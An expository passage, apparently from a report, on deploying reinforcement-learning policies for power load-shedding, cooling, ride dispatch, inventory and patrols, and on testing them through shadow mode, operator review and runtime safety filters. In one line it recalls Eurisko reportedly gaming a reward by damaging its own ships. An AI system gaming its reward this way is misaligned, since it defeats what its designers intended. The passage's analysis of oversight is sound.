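Unequal treatment can also come from the data. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied the order in which crews repair a damaged power network. Disadvantaged communities submitted fewer repair requests, and reinforcement learning agents tended to choose actions with predictable results. A policy could therefore leave an area waiting because less is known about it, even if its designers gave every area the same weight. A ride-hailing policy that sends few cars to outlying areas raises a similar concern.

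### Grids and hospitals also sacrifice on purpose

Allocating real resources sometimes requires sacrifice, and a policy that refused every sacrifice would be more dangerous than one that accepts some. If demand for electricity exceeds supply and the operator cuts no one's power, the whole grid may collapse and take days to restart. Doctors with too few ventilators decide who gets one, and fire crews let some buildings burn to save a street.

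Public services make these choices under rules published in advance. Britain's emergency plan for electricity sorts most homes and businesses into lettered blocks and cuts power to each block in turn for three hours at a time. Protected sites, such as major hospitals, are exempt. South Africa's power company, Eskom, has published timetables so that people can plan around the cuts. Published rules also let households check that others are taking their turn.

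The Texas blackouts of February 2021 show how such rules can fail. Freezing weather shut down power stations and gas supplies, and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts that reached 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts, but so many circuits served hospitals and other critical sites that in many places there were too few others to rotate between, and the same neighbourhoods stayed without power. Utilities also cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which left power stations with even less fuel.

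A learned policy might have avoided the second mistake if its simulator had included the gas network, because it would then have learned that cutting off a gas plant saves a few megawatts at first but, hours later, loses many more. A better policy could not have removed the first problem, because the required cuts were too large to share among the unprotected circuits without long outages.

People could also find out who was responsible. Legislators held public hearings, all three of the state's utility commissioners resigned, and ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive. Federal regulators investigated, and Texas later required gas companies to register critical facilities. Investigators of a learned policy would have one advantage, since they could rerun it on the same data and see what it would have done in other conditions. But they might find that one district stayed dark for four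 days because an engineer had set a weight to 150 after training went well with that value. The public could not have objected in advance, because nobody had presented the weight as a choice about districts.

### What fairness costs in the example

Engineers can write rationing rules into a learned system in several ways. The table shows some of them applied to the six-hour shortage, with each switching operation counted as a loss of 1 MWh.

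| Rule | Hours without power in each district | Switchings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the sum | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 62 |
| No district off for more than 3 hours | 3, 3, 0 | 4 | 64 |
| No district off for more than 2 hours | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 66 |
| Give the worst-off district as much as possible, then minimise switching | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 66 |
| Rank energy first, switching second, the worst-off district third | 6, 0, 0 | 2 | 62 |
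| Rank energy first, the worst-off district second, switching third | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 66 |

A *hard limit* forbids certain outcomes whatever the reward. It is easy to state and check, and a two-hour limit costs only 4 more than the cheapest plan. But it can become impossible to meet. If one district contains a hospital and must stay connected, the other two can be off for two hours each, which covers only four of the six hours. Texas had a similar problem on a far larger scale. Engineers therefore need to decide beforehand which rule the software should relax first, or it will do something nobody chose.

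Training a policy to respect a limit is also different from enforcing the limit. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* uses penalties to discourage violations during training. Once the controller is in use, separate safety software enforces the limits, which is another way of overriding the policy.

*Max-min fairness* makes the worst-off person's share as large as possible. In the example it gives every district four of the six hours, but it ignores everything else. If each switching counted as 100 MWh, the rule would still rotate the cuts, for a total of 660 MWh instead of 260. It also ranks three two-hour cuts and six one-hour cuts equally, because both leave each district with four hours, even though the one-hour cuts need 12 switchings. It therefore needs a second rule to break ties. It must also count disconnected customers, because a rule that counted only connected ones would reward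 cutting off the worst-served customer, as Eurisko is said to have done with its damaged ships.

*Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) studies a stricter version called *leximin*, which first maximises the smallest share, then the second smallest, and so on. The paper also takes the wiring into account, which can change what is fair. Suppose the only line to district B runs through district A. The operator cannot disconnect A without disconnecting B, which would cut 20 MW when only 10 are missing. The best plan for the worst-off then keeps A on throughout and cuts B and C for three hours each, because cutting A too would help nobody.

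Finding the fairest plan can take a lot of computing. Hartman and colleagues proved that even deciding whether every household can have power half the time is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large cases quickly. This holds even when the wiring imposes no restrictions. For networks that branch like a tree, they give an algorithm that gets as close to the leximin plan as the user wants, though greater accuracy takes longer.

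*Ranked objectives* satisfy the most important aim first and use the next one only to choose among the plans that remain. They avoid an exchange rate between customers and switching, but their order strongly affects the result, as the last two rows of the table show. A strict ranking can also let a trivial difference decide the plan. If each reconnection wastes 0.1 MWh, rotation loses 60.3 MWh and cutting one district loses 60.1, so a ranking that puts energy first leaves one district dark for six hours to save 0.2 MWh. Engineers can treat totals within 1% as equal, which puts rotation back among the options. This tolerance is another exchange rate, but it is easier to explain to the public than a weight of 150.

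Power can sometimes be restored more fairly without being restored more slowly. Jiang and colleagues' repair method shortened the average outage by 3.6% and reduced inequality between communities by 14.2%, compared with the best existing methods. In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026), a plan based on equity ended a simulated 30-day period with about 2% of demand unserved, against about 12% for a plan based on distance. The fairer plan also spread work more evenly among repair areas, which may explain why it was faster. Better repair planning can benefit everyone by restoring more power overall, but during a fixed shortage, giving one district an hour of power means another goes without for an hour.

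## Systems in service: cooling, ride dispatch, stock control and patrols

The load-shedding controllers ran only in simulation, but companies have used learned policies to allocate some real resources for years. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) reviewed the public record outside games, robotics and language-model training and found few cases, few of them adequately documented. The learned policy usually made one narrow decision within a system the company already ran, and no company in the review reused a policy trained in a game for another task.

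### YouTube's bit budget

The closest thing to a transfer from games is the use of MuZero to allocate bits among the frames of a compressed video. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns to predict the consequences of its moves instead of being given the rules. A DeepMind team trained it from scratch to set how coarsely each frame is compressed while keeping the whole video under a size limit.

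The team also kept part of the game set-up by having the program compete against its own earlier attempts. It had first tried a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit, but no single penalty suited every video. Under the new scheme, an attempt earned +1 if it beat the running average of earlier attempts on the same video and −1 if it did not, with excess size compared first and picture quality second. Rawat reports that the policy then ran on part of YouTube's live traffic and cut the number of bits by 4% on average.

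A win-or-lose reward suits video compression because a bad choice only produces a blurry frame or a slightly larger file and doesn't affect the next video.

### Google's data centres

Google's cooling system is much better known but less closely connected to games. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. Operators learned from it, for example to spread the load over more machines, but found that applying the recommendations took too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google then gave the system direct control.

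Google's data-centre cooling system uses neural networks to predict, every five minutes, how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, based on readings from thousands of sensors. The system drops settings that break safety limits or whose effects are too uncertain, and sends the best remaining one to the data centre. A local controller checks that setting against a second set of limits before applying it. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the older fixed rules then take over. Google also restricted the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

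Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. This was a before-and-after comparison, so new equipment or other changes at the sites could account for part of the gain.

Sources disagree about whether Google's data centre cooling system used reinforcement learning. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* linked it to the method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program. Rawat does not count it as reinforcement learning without a primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control. However, a later paper by DeepMind and Google staff describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. A network that predicts the result of each setting and retrains on the results of its own choices could be called either reinforcement learning or predictive control.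 The published account mentions no opponent or self-play, so at most a general method came from games.

The system's present role is unclear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still cited a 2016 figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* doesn't mention learned cooling control. It reports that in 2025 the company's data centres used 0.09 units of energy on overheads, such as cooling, for each unit used on computing, compared with an industry average of 0.54. At Google's level, cutting all overheads by 30% would lower total energy use by only 0.027/1.09, or about 2.5%.

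### Two commercial buildings

The later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives a much fuller account, including what went wrong. With the equipment company Trane, the team controlled the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each plant normally ran on rules written by engineers.

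The team had no accurate simulator, so the policy learned on the buildings themselves and retrained every day. Every five minutes it considered up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the sensor readings that each combination would produce over the next 15 minutes. The policy kept a combination only if

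average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

for every reading with an upper limit. With a limit of 45°F, a predicted 44.2°F passes if the networks differ by 0.5°F but fails if they differ by 1°F. The policy then usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tried a promising combination that it was less sure about. That rule for exploring was inspired by a variant of the deep Q-network, the Atari algorithm, and is the most specific link to games.

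The policy and the old rules controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within comfort limits about as often as the rules did. This alternating design gives stronger evidence than Google's comparison with the past. The savings were smaller in hot weather, when the equipment was running near its maximum and the policy had fewer options.

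Several of the problems would also affect a power grid or a factory:

- **Uninformative records.** The old rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from conditions such as the weather. The predictions were accurate but useless for choosing an action. The engineers caught this by testing known relationships, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when little cooling is needed. They ended up training only on the policy's own data, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules.
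- **Unwritten limits.** Building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every limit in advance. The final list had 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings. Some conflicted and left the policy with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the old rules did routinely.
- **Slow decisions.** A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, but the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers took the number of chillers out of the policy's hands and wrote rules for it.
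- **Changing equipment.** Sensors drifted, and chillers lost efficiency as dirt built up, then regained it after cleaning.

The policy learned to correct for some sensor errors. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so the policy set the chiller to 47°F to get water that measured 45°F, the limit, at the main sensor. This was correct because the limit applied to the main sensor's reading. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have delivered water that was too warm while the main sensor's reading looked normal.

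An operator had to flip a switch before the policy could act. Control returned to the old rules automatically if the policy broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. The researchers and Trane could also turn the policy off by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the policy could resume. In 2026, Rawat still classed the work as two field trials, not a lasting rollout.

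The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) found that studies rarely connect how well a model predicts with actual energy savings. The networks that ignored the settings would have looked good in a study that judged them only on their predictions.

### Ride dispatch at DiDi

The Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi matches drivers with passengers tens of millions of times a day. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned dispatcher that became the main one in a large market outside China. A conventional matching program still assigns the drivers every two seconds. The learned part is a table of the income a driver at each location can expect over the rest of the day.

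In a simplified form, the matching program scores each possible trip as

fare + V(destination) − V(driver's present location)

Say a driver in the centre can expect to earn 100 units and a driver on the outskirts 80. A 15-unit trip within the centre scores 15. A 25-unit trip from the centre to the outskirts scores only 25 + 80 − 100 = 5, because the driver ends up in a worse place to find work. The deployed formula also multiplies the score by the chance that the trip goes ahead, weights the terms, and can subtract a penalty for a long pickup.

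The table changes continually while the system runs. For each match, the program moves V(s) a small step towards

p(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − p)γV(s)

where r is the fare, s′ is the destination, γ discounts later income and p is the predicted chance that the trip goes ahead. DiDi could not get reliable results back from individual trips fast enough, so the program updates the table before the trip takes place. Any error in p therefore passes into the values. The same lack of fast feedback kept DiDi from using another component at scale, which would have removed matches likely to end in a cancellation.

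The only thing this system shares with game-playing programs is a basic algorithm, an update rule in the same family as Q-learning. Drivers are not opponents, and the formula does not reward one driver at another's expense.

DiDi tested the dispatcher in five cities for two weeks, switching between it and the existing method every three hours. Rawat gives the results by city.

| City | Calls (millions) | Change in driver income |
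|---|---|---|
| II | 6.08 | +1.255% |
| I | 4.46 | +1.977% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.279% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.739% |
| VI | 0.19 | +0.145% |

The published average, 1.342%, weights each city by its calls, and two cities account for 86% of them. Counting every city equally gives an average of about 0.6%. Drivers in the fourth-largest market earned less. Switching methods every three hours also blurs the comparison somewhat, because each method starts with drivers where the other left them.

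These results don't show whether passengers in poorly served areas wait longer. DiDi judges a dispatcher by driver income, the share of requests that drivers accept and the share that end in a completed trip. All three can improve while service in one district gets worse. The formula gives some reason for concern, since the passenger going to the outskirts scored 5 and the one staying in the centre scored 15. It also favours trips out of poorly served areas once a driver is there, so the overall effect could go either way. DiDi could add waiting time to the penalty, but someone would first have to measure it by district.

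In newer research, a team at DiDi (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave the learned part more control by replacing the separate learning and matching stages with a single learned system. It beat its rivals on benchmarks built from DiDi's data, but these are not tests in live traffic. Without the conventional matching program, an engineer could no longer see directly why a given passenger had to wait.

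### Stock control at Amazon and Alibaba

Stock control is unusual because a company can build a fairly good simulator from its own records. Amazon's *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), by Madeka and colleagues, trains an ordering policy by replaying past demand. If customers wanted 6, 9 and 3 units in three successive weeks, a policy that started each week with 8 in stock would have sold 6, 8 and 3, while one that started with 5 would have sold 5, 5 and 3. The company can test any number of policies on the same record, provided demand doesn't depend on how much is in stock.

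That condition removes much of the sim-to-real gap, but it doesn't always hold. When a product sells out, the records may omit demand from customers who wanted it but couldn't buy it. Shoppers who find an item out of stock may also go elsewhere the next time, so a policy that cuts stock too far could reduce later demand. A replay of the old demand would not reveal this effect.

Little in stock control comes from games, since there is no opponent and hardly any need to explore. Rawat describes Amazon's work as reinforcement learning at industrial scale but leaves it off his list of confirmed deployments. The company was still developing the method in 2025. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) built known features of good ordering rules into the network, partly to make its orders easier to interpret.

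Alibaba has published more about its system in service. According to Rawat, by October 2025 the policy in *DeepStock* (2026) was ordering stock for every product on Alibaba's Tmall shopping platform, more than 100,000 products across about 20 main warehouses. Its authority is wide, but its orders have a simple form:

order = target level − stock on the shelf and on its way

or zero if that is negative. With a target of 120, 50 units on the shelf and 40 on the way, the policy orders 30. The network sets only the target, which a human planner can check at a glance.

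At full rollout, products spent one to two days less in the warehouse and were out of stock no more often than before. Alibaba compared the policy with a simulation of its previous system, so this result too depends on a simulator. In the reward, cutting the share of days out of stock by one percentage point is worth about as much as cutting storage time by two days, which sets a tradeoff between customers finding the product missing and money being tied up in stock.

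The simple form matters because general-purpose algorithms handle this problem badly when data are scarce. In a simulated supply chain, Rawat gave several methods 500 steps each, far fewer than the millions a deep Q-network could practise for in Atari games. The best possible policy cost 6.6 per step, and a learned model combined with the standard form of ordering rule cost 8.0. A deep Q-network without that form cost 211, twice as much as ordering the average past demand.

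Public field results are much scarcer for warehouse robot fleets controlled by learned policies. Rawat's review excludes robotics, and most of the warehouse studies described earlier used simulators or past records.

### Patrols against real opponents

Airport police and park rangers do face opponents, and the main systems built for them came from game theory, not from game-playing programs. ARMOR has scheduled roadside checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) starts from the problem that police cannot cover everything, so an attacker can watch for patterns and exploit them. ARMOR solves a *Stackelberg game*, in which the defender commits to a probability for each possible deployment and the attacker observes these probabilities before choosing a target.

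Suppose an airport has one dog team and two terminals. A successful attack causes a loss of 10 at terminal A and 4 at terminal B, and an attack fails if the team is there. If the team is at A with probability q and at B otherwise, the average loss is 10(1 − q) from an attack on A and 4q from an attack on B. The minimax policy sets q to about 0.71, which makes these equal and limits the average loss to about 2.9, whatever the attacker wants.

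The airport can do better if it knows more about the attacker. An attacker who values both terminals equally will go where the team is less likely to be. With q = 0.51, that is terminal B, and the average loss falls to about 2.0. But an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible would then choose A, for an average loss of 4.9. ARMOR's version of the game assigns a probability to each type of attacker. In this example, setting q = 0.51 helps only if the chance of facing the attacker who wants the most damage is below about 29%.

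*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) reports that users could adjust or override ARMOR's proposed schedule to fit local conditions. But officers who regularly move the same checkpoint risk creating the kind of pattern that the random schedule is meant to avoid. These accounts are too old to establish whether the airport still uses ARMOR.

It is very hard to tell whether such patrols deter anyone. If attackers would otherwise try once every ten years on average, there is a 45% chance of eight years without an attempt even if the patrols have no effect. If the patrols halved the rate, the chance would be 67%. Eight years without an attempt are therefore only weak evidence that the patrols work.

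Poaching is common enough to give more data. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, divides a park into one-kilometre squares, predicts the poaching risk in each and plans patrol routes. Its patrol planner draws on the same kind of game as ARMOR. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that rangers tested the predictions for eight months in 27 areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In a five-month test in another Ugandan park, described in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), rangers found poaching in 38 squares. On average, they found the most where the model had predicted high risk and the least where it had predicted low risk.

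These tests show that the model can tell where poachers are active, but not whether patrols based on it reduce poaching. A trial in China shows why that is hard to measure. In October 2017 rangers followed the predictions for two days and found 22 snares. Over the next few months they made 34 patrols and found 7. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) reports that rangers attributed the drop mainly to tougher government policy. The patrols may also have scared poachers off, moved them elsewhere or taught them to hide snares better. If there were always 20 snares but rangers went from finding a quarter of them to finding a tenth, their count would fall from 5 to 2.

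Success can also make the predictions less accurate. The model learns from how poachers responded to the old patrols, and they may move once the new patrols start. *AI for Social Impact* lists the interaction between the prediction model and the game model as an area for improvement. A system that replaced the game model with a learned policy would face the same problem and need simulated poachers that adapt as real ones do.

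By 2020, PAWS had been field-tested in Uganda, Cambodia, Malaysia and China. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) describes a partnership that would make it available at more than 800 conservation sites, but that figure doesn't show how many sites used it or what effect it had.

### Reporting bias and missing accidents

Most of what is known about these systems comes from the organisations that built them, and the largest figures they report often come from the least demanding tests. The table pairs results from Rawat for four systems, including one not yet discussed, a policy that bids for advertising space on behalf of sellers on Alibaba.

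| System | Larger result | Smaller result |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba stock control | 9.5 fewer days in storage, for a hand-picked tenth of international products | 1 day fewer, for all international products |
| Alibaba advertising | 35.0% more sales per unit spent, for ten advertisers who did not compete for keywords | 6.3% more, for a thousand competing advertisers |
| DiDi dispatch | 5.3% better on the company's main measure, compared with other cities after launch | 1.3% more driver income, alternating with the old method |
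| YouTube compression | 6.3% fewer bits, for the best version on test videos | 4% fewer, on live traffic |

The figures in each pair are only roughly comparable, and DiDi's two figures measure different things. The drop in the advertising case probably also reflects rivalry, because each bidder's gains pushed up costs for the others. When Alibaba added a reward for the advertisers' combined sales, the gain rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. A policy tested alone can therefore look much better than it will once competitors adopt it.

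Randomised comparisons are often difficult. Passengers in a city share the same drivers, so a company can't use a different dispatcher for half the passengers without affecting the rest. Where companies can randomise, the gains from learned systems tend to be small. In a test covering about 50 billion advertisements, Meta's learned bidding system improved the company's main measure by 0.17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.30%.

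Selective publication could produce apparent successes even if no system worked. If 20 companies each tested a useless policy, with measurement noise that had a standard deviation of 2%, about three would see a gain above 2% by chance. If only those three published, readers would see three successes averaging about 3%, which is more than many of the gains reported here. Large tests like Meta's have so little noise that they are much less prone to this problem than small trials that nobody repeats.

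A lack of reported accidents is even weaker evidence. The policy in the building trials was in control for at most about 90 days in total. A policy that caused a serious accident every six months on average would have a 61% chance of getting through 90 days without one. Many likely harms, such as a long wait on the outskirts or a product that is often missing from one warehouse, would not appear in an accident report.

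Any clean record also reflects the policy's limits, its fallback rules and the people watching it. Gamble and Gao wrote in 2018 that Google would widen its system's limits as the technology matured. Years of safe operation within narrow limits would be little evidence of how the system behaves within wider ones, where it has less data and the old limits no longer stop its mistakes.

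## How policies are tested before and after they are given authority

A company can test a policy in stages before giving it more authority, starting where mistakes do no harm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in six other countries, recommends that operators test first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that serve no customers, and only then in live operation. The table divides this process into smaller stages.

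| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen scenarios | The policy runs in its simulator on days left out of training | Memorised answers | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Stress tests | Engineers add line failures, faulty sensors or an attacker | Weakness in known kinds of emergency | Emergencies nobody thought of |
| Logged data | Engineers estimate from past records how the policy would have done | Poor choices where the records contain alternatives | Results of actions nobody took |
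| Hardware in the loop | Real control equipment runs a simulated grid | Delays, wrong units, lost messages | Wrong physics, human reactions |
| Shadow mode | The policy receives live data but its choices have no effect | Bad data, forbidden or strange proposals | Consequences of the proposals |
| Advice | An operator accepts or rejects each proposal | Impractical or confusing advice | Errors that operators also overlook |
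| Limited control | The policy acts in a small area or a narrow range | Effects of its own actions, including customers' reactions | Rare events and effects of scale |
| Wider control | The policy gets more authority, with monitoring and a fallback | Slow drift and some rare failures | Harm that nobody measures |

Reserved scenarios stop being an independent test once engineers use the results to adjust the policy. If they run a policy on 100 reserved weeks, adjust it after each failure and repeat until it passes all 100, they have in effect trained it on those weeks and need a fresh set for the final test.

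Engineers can test how a policy handles rare events much faster by simulating them than by waiting for them. Suppose ice storms come once in 20 years and a policy blacks out the grid in 2 of 100 simulated storms. That implies about one storm blackout every 1,000 years, and with 100 simulations the true rate is unlikely to be worse than one every 300 years. Both estimates assume that the storm rate is correct and the simulated storms are realistic. When the danger is an attacker, engineers should train an attacker against the policy they are testing, because grid and Go programs that looked strong in ordinary tests failed against opponents trained this way.

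### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy has the same probability p of causing a serious failure in any week, and the weeks are independent. The chance of n weeks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a policy runs for 300 weeks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1% a week. At that rate, it would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.99⁵²) of failing at least once in a year.

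| Clean weeks | Upper bound per week | Chance of a failure within a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 5.6% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 41% |
| 1,560 | 0.19% | 10% |

To show that a policy fails less than once in ten years, or 520 weeks, a company needs about 3 × 520 = 1,560 weeks without a failure, which takes 30 years on one grid. If the policy fails once during the test, the company needs about 2,470 weeks in total.

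The bound is the worst case that the record can't rule out, rather than an estimate, so the policy may be far safer. A policy that fails once in ten years on average would have a 56% chance of getting through 300 weeks without a failure, so the clean record is consistent with a good policy. However, a policy that fails once in two years on average would still have about a 6% chance of producing the same record.

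The assumption that test weeks are independent is often the weakest one. If engineers generate 300 test weeks by making ten small variations on each of 30 weather patterns, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent weeks would, and the bound rises to 9.5% a week. Thirty similar buildings can produce 1,560 weeks of experience in a single year, but those weeks are not fully independent because all the buildings go through the same summer.

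The calculation also applies to only one version of the policy. A policy that is retrained every night is strictly a new policy each day. Engineers can still use the older record if they can argue, independently of the formula, that an update changed little.

### Why simulated weeks count for less

A computer can simulate 1,560 weeks in a few days, which seems to remove the problem. But the real failure rate has two parts:

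real rate = rate from causes in the simulator + rate from causes missing from it

Simulated weeks reduce only the uncertainty about how the policy performs in the simulator. Suppose a type of relay on the real grid sticks about once in four years in a way that the policy can't handle, and the simulator doesn't model sticking relays. The policy can then complete a million simulated weeks without a failure and still fail about once every four years on the real grid. The simulation lemma can bound the difference between simulated and real performance only if somebody knows the simulator's largest error.

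Simulated failures are more informative than simulated successes, because a success shows only that the policy can handle the problems programmed into the simulation. When a policy fails on a simulated grid, engineers can check whether the cause also exists on the real one, and it often will.

### Estimates from logged data

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of one decision-maker's choices to estimate how another would have performed. The simplest method gives more weight to records in which the old decision-maker did what the new policy would do:

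estimated value = (1/n) × Σ wᵢRᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the reward in record i, π is the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded action, and b is the old decision-maker's. Suppose operators chose plan X on 90 of 100 evenings and plan Y on 10, more or less at random, and the Y evenings had an average reward of 7. A new policy would always choose Y. Each Y evening gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each X evening a weight of 0, so the estimate is 10 × 10 × 7/100 = 7. Only the 10 Y evenings contribute to this estimate, although the log covers 100.

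Sequences of decisions make this much worse, because the weights multiply. If the operators had a one-in-two chance of matching the policy at each five-minute decision, they would match all 12 decisions in only one hour out of 2¹² = 4,096, and almost never match it for a whole day. If they never took an action the policy prefers, the records don't show its effect, which was the difficulty in the commercial cooling trials.

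Logs of past decisions may omit the reasons for them. If operators chose an action when the evening looked calm, and the log doesn't record what they saw, an estimate made by reweighting logged outcomes wrongly attributes the effects of the calm to that action. Engineers can make the estimate steadier by predicting rewards with a fitted model and using the weights only to correct the model's errors. But where the log has no examples, the estimate depends entirely on the model.

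Logged data are most useful for judging individual decisions where past choices have varied, such as which of two advertisements to show or which driver to send. Grid operators can use them to rule out obviously bad proposals, but not to show that a policy will run the grid reliably through a winter.

### Hardware in the loop and shadow mode

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the policy sends its commands to real controllers and relays, while a computer calculates in real time how the grid would respond and feeds the readings back. If a relay takes two seconds to confirm a command and the policy repeats the command after one, this test will expose the fault, which a software simulator that carries out commands instantly would miss. CISA suggests software copies of the controllers as a faster alternative when physical effects don't matter. The grid itself is still simulated, so any mistakes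 in the simulated physics remain.

Shadow mode replaces the simulated data with live data, which can reveal a sensor that reports in the wrong units, a substation missing from the policy's map, or a proposal that breaks a local rule. Engineers can also run every proposal through the control room's software to see whether the grid would survive a further failure.

A high rate of agreement with the operators is weak evidence that a policy works. Four weeks of five-minute decisions include 8,064 chances to act. If the operators act 40 times, a policy that never does anything agrees with them 99.5% of the time. Engineers should count agreement only where somebody acted or a line was heavily loaded, and ask an experienced operator to judge the disagreements without being told which choice was the policy's.

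Shadow mode also can't test a multi-step plan. Suppose the policy proposes splitting a substation at 8:00 and the operator doesn't do it. At 8:05 the policy receives data from the grid as the operator left it, and proposes another first step. After a month, the log contains thousands of first steps but none of the steps that would have followed them. It also contains no customer reactions, because the policy hasn't done anything customers could react to.

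### Checking advice under time pressure

Most grid companies that use machine learning in the control room use it only to advise human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, describes real-time recommendations that help operators make faster, better-informed decisions. These two benefits can conflict, because an operator who decides faster has less time to check whether the recommendation is wrong.

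If a policy makes a proposal every five minutes and a proper check takes four, the operator spends 48 minutes of every hour checking. During a storm, when proposals matter most and the operator is also busy answering phones, he or she only glances at each one. An operator who has seen 500 good proposals in a row also has a sensible reason to check the next one less carefully. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated aids *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people flying a simulated aircraft with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. The experiment did not involve control room professionals, so the size of the effect may differ for them.

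A second program that flags doubtful advice helps less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 5 proposals in 1,000 are bad, and the program flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. It raises about 54 flags, but only 4 or 5 are correct. An operator who finds that about 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms will probably start to ignore them. For this reason, CISA tells companies to compare how often false alarms occur with how often the real problem does.

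CISA also warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and recommends training them to check its output against other evidence, such as voltage readings. Companies can measure how well staff do this by planting bad proposals in training sessions, which TenneT's trial of its GridOptions tool did not do. If operators catch all of 60 planted errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate is about 5%, but that bound may not hold for other kinds of errors or for operators who don't know they are in a training session.

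Sending fewer proposals and sending them earlier, as GridOptions does with its day-ahead plans, would also help. Engineers have to build the check into software for decisions made within seconds, because human approval is not a real safeguard at that speed.

### Runtime safety filters

A *runtime safety filter* is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any it predicts will break a limit. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one on the 14-substation grid in Grid2Op. The filter simulates one step ahead and makes no change to the grid if the action would overload a line. Malik also tried a two-level design, in which the policy picks a broad switching goal and a separate layer carries it out.

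Each test began with the forced loss of a line and lasted up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line load | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter tripled survival without any retraining. Lines still reached 114% of their limit on average, because a filter can only block harmful actions, and doing nothing after an outage may also overload a line.

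The last row is limited evidence for the filter. An average of 0.25 rejections over 20 runs means five in total, so in at least 15 runs the filter rejected nothing and the two-level policy survived by itself. Malik did not report this test for the two-level policy without a filter, so the filter's contribution in the other runs is unknown. Even with no collapses in 20 runs, the 95% upper bound on the chance of collapse after such an outage is 14%.

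On a larger grid that the policies had not trained on, every version, including the plain policy, survived all 200 steps. The highest line load was nearly the same for the plain policy (88%) and the two-level policy with a filter (87%). The test may have been too short or too easy to show whether the filter helps.

A filter that checks only one step ahead misses overloads that develop slowly. Suppose an action leaves a line at 96% of its limit now, demand will push it to 104% in half an hour, and the only substation that could relieve it has just switched and can't switch again in time. The filter allows the action because the next step is safe. Malik cites delayed overloads as a reason to look further ahead. The filter also depends on the accuracy of its grid model. If the model underestimates loads by 5%, a line it shows at 97% of its limit is actually at about 102%, so engineers need a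 safety margin at least as large as the model's likely error.

Filters work best for limits that software can calculate, such as line loads, voltages and the number of switching operations. They can't reject an action for being unfair or for annoying a neighbouring grid company unless someone has defined a way to measure that.

### Policies that operators can read

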